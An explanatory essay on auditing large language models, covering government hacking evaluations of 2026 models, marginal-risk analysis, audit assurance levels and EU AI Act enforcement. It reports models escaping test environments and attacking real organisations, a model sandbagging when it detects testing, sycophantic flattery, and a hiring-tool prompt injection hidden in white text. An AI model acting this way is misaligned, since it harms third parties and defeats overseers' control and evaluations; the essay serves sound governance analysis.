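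### Hacking ability in 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also tested it on The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

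By that measure, the ability had appeared suddenly. Measured in steps, the change was more gradual. On average, the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16 steps and Mythos Preview completed 22. The formula for the ten-token answer shows how both can be true. If all 32 steps were independent and equally hard, raising the chance of success at each from 90% to 97% would raise the chance of completing all of them from 3% to 38%.

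The test was easier than a real attack on a well-run company because the institute gave the model access to the network, nobody was defending that network, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. But the model was still improving when it reached the institute's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, so a user who paid for more computing might get further with the same model.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen sets of hacking tests into one index, which put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. Most of these tests measure how well a model can exploit a known software weakness. The evidence that Mythos Preview was also much better at finding weaknesses is less clear. Twenty-one organisations recorded 262% more serious weaknesses in May than the 2025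 baseline, but Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of its models to the search. Earlier models might have found many of the same weaknesses with the same funding. In curl, a heavily checked program, Mythos Preview found one minor weakness and raised four false alarms.

Epoch AI also cleared up a disagreement about whether Mythos Preview was any better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Some evaluators had tested an early version of Mythos Preview that performed about as well as GPT-5.5. The version that Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April was much stronger, so the early results did not apply to it, even though both versions had the same name.

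By December the institute had a harder test, which it had spent five months building and expected to remain difficult for some time. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the test, a simulated company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the results for three OpenAI models.

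| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs, out of those completed | None | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | – | $429 | $168 |

The models worked without human help, and the institute had turned off the safeguards that OpenAI applies to public versions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also notes that the network had automated defences but no security team watching it, was smaller than most company networks and had no real users. A setup error gave the models more initial access than intended, as if they already had a foothold in the network, though they had no passwords. The test therefore does not show that the models could break in from outside, avoid detection or damage a live company. But the institute regards the result as a minimum, because the models may be able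 to do more than the test required.

The results also support OpenAI's own "Critical" rating for both Astra models. OpenAI gives that rating to a model that can either find and exploit unknown weaknesses in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal.

GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out in July, failed every attempt, so results on Zero Energy went from no success to complete success within a few months. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* covers a wider range of tasks and shows a less abrupt change. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17% of the hard challenges and GPT-6 Astra solved 39%, while neither solved any in the most difficult group. The institute acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time or different prompts.

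Forecasters underestimated how fast models would get better at hacking. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the institute tracks the length of task, in human working time, that the best models can complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded that projection too. Over a year, the task length grows about 2.8 times at the first rate and almost six times at the second.

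General models can learn to hack without anyone training them to do it. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports the institute's view that the skill increasingly comes as a by-product of improvements in programming and in working independently. A developer trying to build a better programming assistant may also make it better at hacking, and an audit limited to the product's stated purpose could miss that skill.

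The risk to the public then depends heavily on safeguards, which vary between versions. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with restrictions on help with hacking, but offers approved security specialists a more permissive version. An audit of one version would not show whether the other is safe.

Open-weight models have no such gatekeeper. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the AI Security Institute estimates open-weight models trail the best closed models at hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten months. If that gap held, models as capable at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra would become available for anyone to download and alter between about March and June 2027. The institute cautions that its estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the most recent jumps in capability.

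### Who knows enough to test the product?

Adaptation splits the knowledge an auditor needs between the model's developer and its deployer. The developer knows how it trained and tested the model, but often doesn't know what a customer will use it for. The deployer knows the use, but usually reaches the model over the internet and can't see its training data or parameters. If the weights are open, the deployer can read the parameters, but can't tell from them what text the developer used or what it left untested.

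Suppose a software company fine-tunes a closed model on code from a contractor, most of which contains hidden flaws. The model's developer tested it thoroughly before the fine-tuning, and the software company confirms afterward that the new version writes programs that run. The software company then uses the same version to answer customers' questions, and some of the answers are harmful. Neither company tested for the problem that fine-tuning introduced.

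The developer could inspect the data customers upload for fine-tuning, but Betley and colleagues warn that this may not catch deliberate attempts to undo safety training, because the data need not contain every kind of harm the developer wants to prevent. The deployer could test the finished product more widely, but would have to repeat the tests whenever the developer updated the model, and might not notice an update that came without a new name, as GPT-4o's did. Neither company has all the information, so this responsibility gap would exist however the law divided their duties.

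The best reply is that most deployments are narrow. A company that uses an LLM to sort invoices doesn't need to test 102,400 configurations, because it uses only one. It can collect typical invoices, keep the prompt constant and count the mistakes. If a hiring tool uses an LLM to score applicants, an auditor can run the same impact-ratio test on it as on pymetrics' models. A tool that can output only a score can't encourage an applicant to do something dangerous, even if the underlying model might do so in a chat.

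This argument is strong for products that tightly limit their inputs and outputs. It is weaker for a customer-service assistant, which accepts any question and replies in free text even if its purpose is narrow. It is also based on the number of deployments rather than the number of users. Thousands of narrow tools may together have fewer users than ChatGPT, which people use for almost anything.

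Testing each product also wouldn't have revealed what the Astra models could do to a network. A company that sorts invoices has no reason to look for hacking ability, and it couldn't have repeated the institute's test, which used a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra with the safeguards off.

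## Are these risks new in kind, and why do older audits not fit them?

Most harms from LLMs have a precedent. Before ChatGPT, people found false medical advice through search engines, and hiring software repeatedly rejected the same applicants. Scale isn't new either, because search engines and recommender systems (the software that chooses what each person sees on a social network) reached billions of people first. Even Mökander and colleagues, who want audits designed for LLMs, concede that the challenges may not be distinct from those of earlier systems.

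Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue at length for continuity between AI and earlier technologies in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, whose large effects took decades to arrive. They think regulators are right to focus more on how people use AI than on how companies develop it, with exceptions such as transparency rules. A developer can't foresee every use of a general model, and the model often lacks the context needed to recognize a harmful one. For example, someone who asks for a persuasive email may want it for marketing or for phishing. They would rather rely on email filters to stop phishing than on a model that refuses to write persuasively.

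Older systems, even some with a single, clear task, also failed in ways that their testers missed. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the company Epic that predicted sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly predicting diagnoses that doctors had already made.

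Their argument is weakest where it infers continuity from gradual change. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, calls this a non sequitur, since a technology can arrive slowly and still be unlike anything before it. A reviewer for Jotwell, a journal about legal scholarship, adds that the argument doesn't extend to laws against harms that generative AI causes today, such as misinformation and deepfakes.

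But these sceptics still support audits. In a follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan list auditing among the measures that both camps support. Someone can believe that the risks are old and still want auditors to look for them. Whether the risks are new matters more for deciding if the existing kinds of audit are adequate.

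### What a model adds to existing tools

One way to test for novelty is to ask how much harm a model adds to what people could already do. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, call this the marginal risk:

marginal risk = risk with the model − risk without it

Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for estimating how much risk a model adds. The analyst identifies the threat and who might carry it out, establishes how much of that risk already exists, and describes the existing defences. The analyst then gathers evidence of the risk the model adds, judges how easily people could defend against it, and states the assumptions behind the answer. Kapoor and colleagues wrote the steps for open-weight models, but they also work for closed ones. When they checked seven published studies of misuse against the steps, they found six of the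 studies incomplete.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to attackers who use a model to find weaknesses in software, and judged the marginal risk to be low. Attackers already had fuzzers, which feed software huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks. The researchers knew of no case in which a malicious user had succeeded with an open model, and defenders could use the same models with better access to their own systems. In reaching this judgment, they assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

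By 2026 that assumption was in dispute. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI is making attacks faster, larger and more sophisticated, as Uren (2026) reports in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. But a month after Mythos was released, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that the worst fears looked exaggerated. Kapoor and Narayanan note that fuzzers had been "superhuman" at finding weaknesses for years, but concede that AI might upset the balance between attackers and defenders again, and that hospitals, schools and power grids are at real risk.

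Part of this disagreement comes from treating finding a weakness and carrying out a whole attack as the same threat. Kapoor and colleagues recommend analysing such threats separately. When the AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview, it found continued improvement on individual hacking exercises but significant improvement on attacks with many steps. A fuzzer can't use the weakness it finds to work its way through a company network, as GPT-6.2 Astra later did in a simulation. The 2024 verdict may therefore still hold for finding weaknesses, but there is no close earlier comparison for whole attacks. Even the Astra test doesn't measure marginal risk, because that depends on existing defences and the simulated network had no security team.

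It is harder to argue that the risk of biological weapons is new. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, since the information is already online and the main defence is to restrict dangerous materials and equipment. Two 2024 studies cited by Kapoor and colleagues found that LLMs gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding the necessary information. The evidence has since shifted a little. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) lists virology test scores of about 22% for experts, about 30% for a 2024 model and about 52% for a 2026 model. It describes the newer model's "uplift", the help it gives people with biological tasks, as "modest". Any such estimate could be too low if a model detects that it is being tested and underperforms as a result.

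To measure uplift, researchers give one group the model and another only the existing tools. Suppose that 13 of 100 people with the model complete a difficult laboratory plan, compared with 10 of 100 with a search engine. The model has raised the completion rate by three percentage points, or 30% in relative terms. The test that hiring auditors use to compare two rates gives z ≈ 0.7, well below the usual threshold of 1.96. The researchers would need about 870 people in each group for a gap of that size to reach the threshold. A small trial that finds no significant uplift is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

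Someone also has to decide how much uplift is too much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one developer's policy for setting its limit at "material uplift" beyond public research and tools without defining "material". The choice of baseline also matters. If each of five new models raised an attacker's chance of success by 10% over the previous one, each release would look almost harmless, but together they would raise it by 61% (1.1⁵ = 1.61).

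The test can also show that a risk is large. Kapoor and colleagues judged that open image generators, which aren't LLMs, considerably increased the risk of fake sexual images. People had made such images with Photoshop for years, but a fine-tuned generator let non-experts target a particular person much more easily, and plausible defences were hard to find.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools. It also warns that a comparison at release can't settle how much harm will follow, because later fine-tuning can weaken a model's protections. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't weigh benefits against risks or cover dangers that nobody has thought of. The test also covers only deliberate misuse, so it doesn't fit harms that involve no attacker, such as a chatbot flattering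 its users.

### Differences of degree and of kind

For an auditor, a difference is one of degree if the older methods would still work with more tests, time or money, and one of kind if those methods depend on something that no longer exists.

| | Single-purpose system | LLM | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | One task, which the vendor defines | Whatever deployers and users ask for, including things nobody planned | Kind |
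| Output | A score, label or recommendation | Free text or code, and actions if the model has tools | Degree |
| Population | Usually a known list of people, or groups the auditor can sample | Anyone who uses it, and anyone they use it on | Degree |
| Stability | Usually the same answer until the vendor changes the system | Answers vary, and both developers and deployers make changes | Degree |
| Responsible party | Usually a vendor and a known deployer | A developer, many deployers, and perhaps nobody traceable for an altered open copy | Degree |

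Four of the five differences already existed in some older systems. The face products were components with no list of the people they would analyse, and recommender systems changed constantly. Software could also act without a person checking each step. Narayanan and Kapoor mention the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices in which automated trading may have played a part. Free text is harder to score than a label, but people or another LLM can grade it. A difference of degree can still make an audit impractical. For example, few auditors could run the three million tests needed to rule out a one-in-a-million failure.

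Older audits began with a defined job for the system. A general model has no such job, so no amount of testing can establish its overall error rate. It can also acquire abilities that its developer did not aim for, such as attacking computer networks, whereas a face classifier does not gain such abilities as it gets better at classifying faces.

Like an LLM, a personal computer has no defined task, and nobody audits one for everything its owner might do. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar comparison when they write that building a model nobody can misuse is like building a computer nobody can use for bad things. The comparison is fair about intentions, since neither machine can detect what its owner is planning. But a computer's owner needs a program and the skill to write or find it, while an LLM can supply much of the skill. That is a good reason to find out what the model can do, even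 if no test could establish everything that people will do with it.

This difference in kind also applies more to the model itself than to some products built on it. When a deployer restricts an LLM to one job, the auditor again has a specific task to assess.

### Which of the seven claims follow?

Mökander and colleagues reviewed 126 documents on AI auditing, compared existing methods with the problems that LLMs raise, and refined their proposal through more than 20 interviews. They make seven claims about what LLM audits need, some of which depend more than others on features specific to LLMs.

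Their claim that technology audits need significant changes follows directly from LLMs' lack of a defined task. They don't extend this claim to governance audits, because they think existing methods for examining a company's management suit LLM developers. They also claim that auditing compliance alone is unlikely to be enough. This is partly justified, because no single sector's rules can cover a model that people use in every sector. Their other reason, that standards for LLMs had yet to emerge in 2023, would weaken as lawmakers and standards bodies wrote them.

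The claim that model audits will play a key role has more mixed support. Mökander and colleagues argue for it because developers know little about how others will use their models. But if auditors don't know either, they may test for the wrong things. The claim is strongest for abilities that carry over from one product to another, such as hacking. It is weaker for discrimination because, as Mökander and colleagues accept, what counts as unjust varies with the context and jurisdiction.

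They are right that auditing must continue after release, but one of their reasons is weak. They write that LLMs can learn from new data, yet a footnote acknowledges that a model no longer updates once its developer has frozen it. A better reason is that developers sometimes change a model without announcing it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Recommender systems change too, so the need for continued auditing isn't unique to LLMs.

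The same goes for their claim that audits must examine both the organisation and the technology. OpenAI's sycophantic update supports it, because the test scores looked good and only the staff had doubts. But pymetrics's auditors also had to examine both the code and the company's release checklist. Mökander and colleagues also argue that audits must be external because internal auditors face a conflict of interest. They think fast progress and fierce competition make this conflict worse for LLMs, which is plausible, but the basic argument applies to any company.

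They give the least support for their remaining claim, that audits need active collaboration between auditor and developer. An auditor needs access to a closed model's parameters and training data, but a law could compel a reluctant company to provide it. Their paper also contains a counterexample. The *Gender Shades* study was an external audit, yet they note that the companies in it quickly improved their products after Buolamwini and Gebru published the results.

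### Three audits that feed each other

Under their proposal, a governance audit examines the developer. The auditor reviews how the company manages quality and risk, makes sure there is a dated record of each model's purpose, data and tests, and maps who is responsible when something fails. This audit needs the most access, including to staff and internal documents. The full report goes to the company's management and directors and usually stays private.

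A model audit takes place after the initial training and before release. The auditor can examine things that don't depend on how the model will be used, such as gaps in the training data, or test the model on many possible uses and combine the results. Mökander and colleagues recommend auditing properties that matter ethically, carry over to products built on the model, and can be measured with existing tools. Their examples are performance, robustness to unexpected inputs, resistance to leaking training data, and truthfulness. A combined score depends on how much weight each use gets. A model that scores 90 on medical questions and 60 on legal ones averages 75 if they count equally, 84 if medicine counts for four-fifths, and 66 if law counts for four-fifths.

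An application audit of a product has two parts. In the first, auditors check whether the product's purpose is legal and ethical, and whether it fits the uses the developer intended for the model. In the second, they set the purpose aside and assess the product's effects on people and the environment, before and after release. Auditors can often do this without seeing inside the model.

Each audit produces information used in another. The governance audit establishes which uses the developer intends and forbids, and the model audit reports the model's limitations. The application auditor uses both to judge whether the deployer has chosen a suitable model and allowed for its weaknesses. Records of what the product does in real use then go back to the developer, who should use them to correct the model and update its documentation. The next governance audit checks whether the developer has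 a process for doing so.

Mökander and colleagues want governance and model audits to be compulsory for every developer, but application audits only in selected cases. Different organisations could do the three audits, since they require different skills, such as interviewing executives, testing a neural network and applying employment law. However, the system relies on companies reporting problems to each other, and a vendor may not want to send records of its product's failures to the model's developer, particularly if the developer sells a competing product.

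### An LLM that ranks job applicants

In a hypothetical example, a vendor builds a tool on another company's LLM. The tool reads résumés, ranks the applicants and writes a sentence explaining each ranking. An employer receives applications from 200 women and 200 men, and the tool shortlists 48 women and 52 men. The selection rates are 24% and 26%, so the impact ratio is 0.92 and the tool passes.

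The employer then interviews in the order of the ranking and fills its vacancies after 20 interviews. The top 20 are five women and 15 men, so the interview rates are 2.5% for women and 7.5% for men. The impact ratio is 0.33, and the difference is statistically significant (z ≈ 2.3). An auditor who looked only at the shortlist would have missed this difference.

Some faults wouldn't show up in an impact ratio at any stage. A tool that picked applicants at random would tend towards a ratio of 1, but it would be useless to the employer and unfair to the best applicants. A tool that overlooked a qualification for 5% of the people in each group would wrong 20 applicants without changing the ratio much. A tool might also produce a different shortlist each time it ran on the same résumés, with the same proportions of women and men.

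A governance audit could find that the developer had never intended the model for hiring, or had no procedure for warning vendors before an update. A model audit could find that the ranking changes with the order of the résumés, or that applicants can raise their rank by hiding an instruction to the model in white text. An application audit could calculate the impact ratio at each stage of hiring, run the same applicants through the tool several times, and compare its written explanations with the résumés.

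The benefit of connecting the audits is clearest when the order of the résumés affects how the model ranks them. The model auditor reports this weakness, and the application auditor checks whether the vendor shuffles the résumés and averages several rankings. If records from several vendors still show the problem, the developer has reason to retrain the model, and the next governance audit can check whether it did.

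An experienced auditor of hiring software could have found many of these faults without the other two audits. The gap at the top of the ranking has nothing to do with LLMs, and an auditor can repeat a test on any system. With the other audits, the auditor knows in advance where to look, and somebody can fix a fault in the model for every vendor at once.

### How much confidence an audit can give

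Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence to place in an auditor's conclusion. For example, three weeks spent testing a company's model and a year spent reading its internal records could give outsiders very different grounds for trust. The level applies whether the conclusion is good or bad, so an auditor could have very high confidence that a company's safeguards are poor.

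| Level | Length | Main evidence | What it could miss | Readiness, as forecast in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Tests of one system, some internal information and the company's own statements | Differences between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; concealment | Feasible already |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Internal records, interviews, deeper access to the main systems, and repeats of some company tests | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
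| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access, continuous monitoring and records of computing use | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several teams | Completely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

Only AAL-1 had a track record when Brundage and colleagues wrote. They say one of the first examples was when METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. AAL-2 should be feasible by now if their forecast was right, but that depended on investment in standard methods and in ways to protect companies' secrets. They described AAL-3 as very difficult at the time and AAL-4 as infeasible, and their forecast dates for both assumed that significant investment would begin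 soon. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for developers near the frontier and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. AAL-4 is meant for purposes such as verifying an agreement on AI safety between the US and China.

The levels also differ in how much of the company they cover. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge the company as a whole because an accurate finding about one model can give a false impression of the rest. A company may have internal models, or versions for particular customers, that are riskier than the product the auditor tested. It may also change a filter, prompt or tool after the audit without changing the model.

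Testing components separately can mislead too. A model that refuses dangerous requests in a chat may still do damage when software links many harmless-looking steps together. Conversely, strong outside controls may keep a risky model fairly safe. Good security around a public product is also weak evidence that the servers where the company stores its models are secure. If thieves copy the parameters, they can run the model without the filters that the auditor approved. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two leading AI companies have had research secrets stolen.

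For these reasons, they want a lead auditor to consider the models, the computing hardware and the company's management together. The audit would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots, but not slower changes, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI. Many of the co-authors work for organisations that test or audit AI, including METR, and could benefit if companies adopted the plan. But their argument for looking beyond a single model doesn't depend on who does the audit.

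Brundage and colleagues' plan is also narrower than that of Mökander and colleagues in one respect. It covers companies that develop the most advanced closed models but not those that only build products on them, so none of the four levels would apply to the vendor of the hiring tool. They expect separate checks on how such products behave in high-risk settings. They add that an audit of a company like the vendor can be fully credible only if somebody has also audited the underlying model.

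## Would it be enough to audit the applications?

Some critics see no need to audit the underlying model. They argue that a model harms nobody until someone uses it, and that the same output can be useful to one person and help another commit a crime. They think regulators should write rules for fields such as hiring, medicine and lending, and have auditors check only the products people use there.

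### Why harm depends on context

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, make this case mainly about misuse. In their phishing example, the danger is in the linked web page or the attachment, which the model doesn't have access to when it writes the email. A more capable model would have the same problem because it would still lack this information.

Suppose a model receives a million requests for persuasive emails, and 1,000 of them come from criminals who word their requests just like everyone else. If the model can't tell the two groups apart, it can block 90% of the criminals' requests only by refusing about 90% of all requests, including about 899,000 honest ones.

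The argument also applies to biological weapons and disinformation. Most of what a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask is general biology, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering questions to be certain of never helping. A propagandist could use even a model that never wrote a false sentence, by asking it for accurate summaries of news stories and adding misleading context afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research which found that true but misleading content on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false content did.

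If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, an auditor can't certify that a model is safe from misuse, however many tests it passes. Auditing an application is more manageable because its task is known and there is often a law to apply. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they still favoured rules on how AI is used.

Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay makes a narrower argument than its title may suggest. They make exceptions for material that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children, and for copyrighted text that a model has memorised. Their argument applies less strongly to bias and accidents. It does not cover bad medical and legal advice, for which they accept that studying models makes sense.

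They also want outsiders to test what the newest models let attackers do, so that defenders get early warning. They don't trust developers to do this well. A developer that discovers its model can automate a cyber attack may be unable to prevent that use, and would then have to admit that it was knowingly releasing a dangerous tool, so it is better off not finding out. This is an argument for independent examination of models, though the examiner would warn defenders rather than certify the model. The essay therefore gives little support for auditing only applications.

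### What an application audit can't reach

In a direct reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, O'Keefe (2024) agrees that many safeguards belong in the product or its surroundings, but argues that some belong in the model. O'Keefe thinks blanket statements that rule out either place are unhelpful.

Some faults begin in the developer's work. OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o's training in April 2025 made the model sycophantic for every ChatGPT user at once. Suppose that 1,000 products share such a fault, and that each product's auditor has a 60% chance of finding it. About 400 products would keep the fault. The deployers of the other 600 could rewrite their prompts or add a filter, but with a closed model only the developer could correct the training. Application audits would still help, because deployers could report the fault to the developer, but many people would already have used the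 faulty products by then. A deployer's auditor also cannot check how well the developer protects the model's parameters from theft.

ChatGPT is an application, so a rule limiting audits to applications would cover it. But people use it for help with medical questions, schoolwork, legal letters and loneliness, and an auditor would have to test all of these uses. That would be very close to auditing the model itself, so the rule would spare OpenAI less scrutiny than it seems to.

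Deployers also know too little about the models they buy, which a law can partly correct. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) notes that developers of general-purpose models must document certain information for regulators or for the companies that build on their models. Those companies can now report a developer's suspected violations through a dedicated channel. The documentation helps an honest deployer choose a suitable model, but it is the developer's own account. A deployer who doubts it needs someone with enough access to the model to check it.

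The events of summer 2026 exposed a larger gap. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test and breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic found that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). In September, Google said that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. It had guessed passwords and used other credentials that it treated as permitted in the test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

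No application auditor could have prevented these incidents, because the models were not running in a customer's product. Supporters of regulating uses could fairly answer that testing is also a use, and that the failures lay partly in the test environments. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's point about context. But an auditor would have needed access to the developer to examine those environments, and how much freedom to allow a model depends on what it can do. Three years earlier, *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (Korzekwa, 2023) had objected to treating AI like an ordinary product.

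### Discrimination needs a context

The critics are largely right about unjust discrimination. Treating 60-year-olds differently from 30-year-olds may be illegal when ranking job applicants, but it may be good medicine when deciding whom to invite for cancer screening. An auditor who has only the model can therefore measure a difference in treatment but can't judge whether it is unjust.

An auditor can't calculate even the impact ratio until somebody uses the model's ranking to select people, and the result can change with the number selected. That is why the hypothetical hiring tool described earlier passed at the shortlist but failed at the interview, where the result depended on how many people the employer chose to interview.

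A model audit can still give useful warning. After Bone and colleagues' results, for example, an employer should check how a tool treats older applicants. But judging whether a particular employer has wronged anyone requires an application audit, under the law that applies to that employer.

### Regulating the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that laws on the most advanced AI should cover large developers as companies, rather than particular models or uses. Dean Ball wrote the paper with Ketan Ramakrishnan before joining the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy.

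This approach suits the incidents of 2026, because a company can be responsible for what happens in its test environment even if it never sells the model. It also avoids arguments about when an updated model counts as a new one. GPT-4o and Mythos Preview both changed but kept their names.

A law that targets models needs some way to pick out the dangerous ones, and legislators have often used the computing power that went into training. A common estimate is

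C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations. The European Union presumes that a model carries "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10²⁵. This model falls just below the line, and a company could train ten like it without crossing. A rule that looked at the company's total computing or research spending could include it.

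Narayanan and Kapoor complained in 2024 that policymakers had settled on a similar threshold, 10²⁶, "rather arbitrarily". Caputo (2025) explains why such thresholds once made sense. When developers improved their models mainly by enlarging pre-training, a regulator could track the resources they needed and roughly predict the next model's abilities. Caputo saw increasing evidence that this period was ending. Mythos Preview, for example, got better at hacking as testers let it use more tokens, an improvement that a limit on training would not reflect.

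Rules for large companies also have a weakness, because small companies may not stay harmless. If open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, a small firm could soon download and adapt a model that only a very large company could have built the year before. Regulating a company also changes who is responsible and how far an auditor may look, but someone still has to test whether the company's models work as it believes. OpenAI had a release process in April 2025 and still released the sycophantic update.

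### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act now regulates both uses of AI and the models themselves. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the law in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT came out. The proposal sorted AI systems by their intended use. It banned a few uses, set strict duties for "high-risk" ones, required openness about some others and left the rest mostly alone. The Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, still describes the law as a set of rules about "specific uses of AI". Its examples of high-risk uses include software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who can get a loan.

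A model that could do all of these things did not clearly fit that scheme. During the negotiations, lawmakers added duties for developers of "general-purpose AI models", a category that includes LLMs. In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy argued that codes of conduct would be enough for such models. But the final law, which entered into force in August 2024, made the duties binding.

Lawmakers who set out to regulate uses thus came to think that this was not enough. Their change of mind is some evidence that they were right, since they had a reason to defend their original design, but the evidence is weak. They changed the text while ChatGPT was constantly in the news, and the result was a political compromise. Nobody can compare today's EU with one that regulated only uses.

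The Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. All developers of such models must keep technical documents, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, try to make them fail, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

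A developer's evaluation of its own model is not an external audit. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, comes closer to requiring one. Companies that sign it promise to have qualified, independent evaluators assess any of their models with systemic risk. They may skip this if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they have looked for a suitable evaluator and not found one.

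The second exception could matter a great deal. Few independent evaluators can assess the most advanced models, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, has held a workshop on what makes an evaluator qualified and independent (European Commission, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*).

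Signing the Code is voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed, and Christoph names Meta as the most prominent developer that has not. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act, but it has to show its compliance in some other way and can expect more questions from the Commission.

### What the EU enforces now

| Part of the Act | Start |
|---|---|
| Bans on eight practices, such as social scoring | Applied from February 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
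| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | Applied from August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with a chatbot; labelling deepfakes | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on systems that make sexual images of children, or of adults without consent | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | Postponed from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
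| Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

*EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the last two dates come from a package of amendments. The EU therefore began enforcing its rules on models before most of its rules on high-risk uses, the reverse of the order in which it wrote them. The Commission had proposed linking the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards and other support, according to a Council of the EU document, so the delay doesn't mean that lawmakers now think uses matter less. But it weakens the argument that application audits are easier because each field already has its rules. A job applicant rejected by a CV-sorting tool in early 2027 can rely on older laws, such as those against discrimination, but not yet on the Act's high-risk duties.

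National authorities will do much of the enforcement for high-risk uses, and many were slow to prepare. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 EU member states had told the Commission who their main contact was.

The AI Office supervises the models directly. According to Christoph, it can demand documents, and if they are not enough, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk or, in an extreme case, withdraw the model from the market. The maximum fine for breaking the rules is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

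These powers let a regulator have a closed model examined without the developer's agreement, which a voluntary audit requires. The amendments also gave the Office authority over products made by the company that built the underlying model. The Office can therefore examine ChatGPT together with its model, but a national authority would normally oversee a hiring tool that another company builds on the same model.

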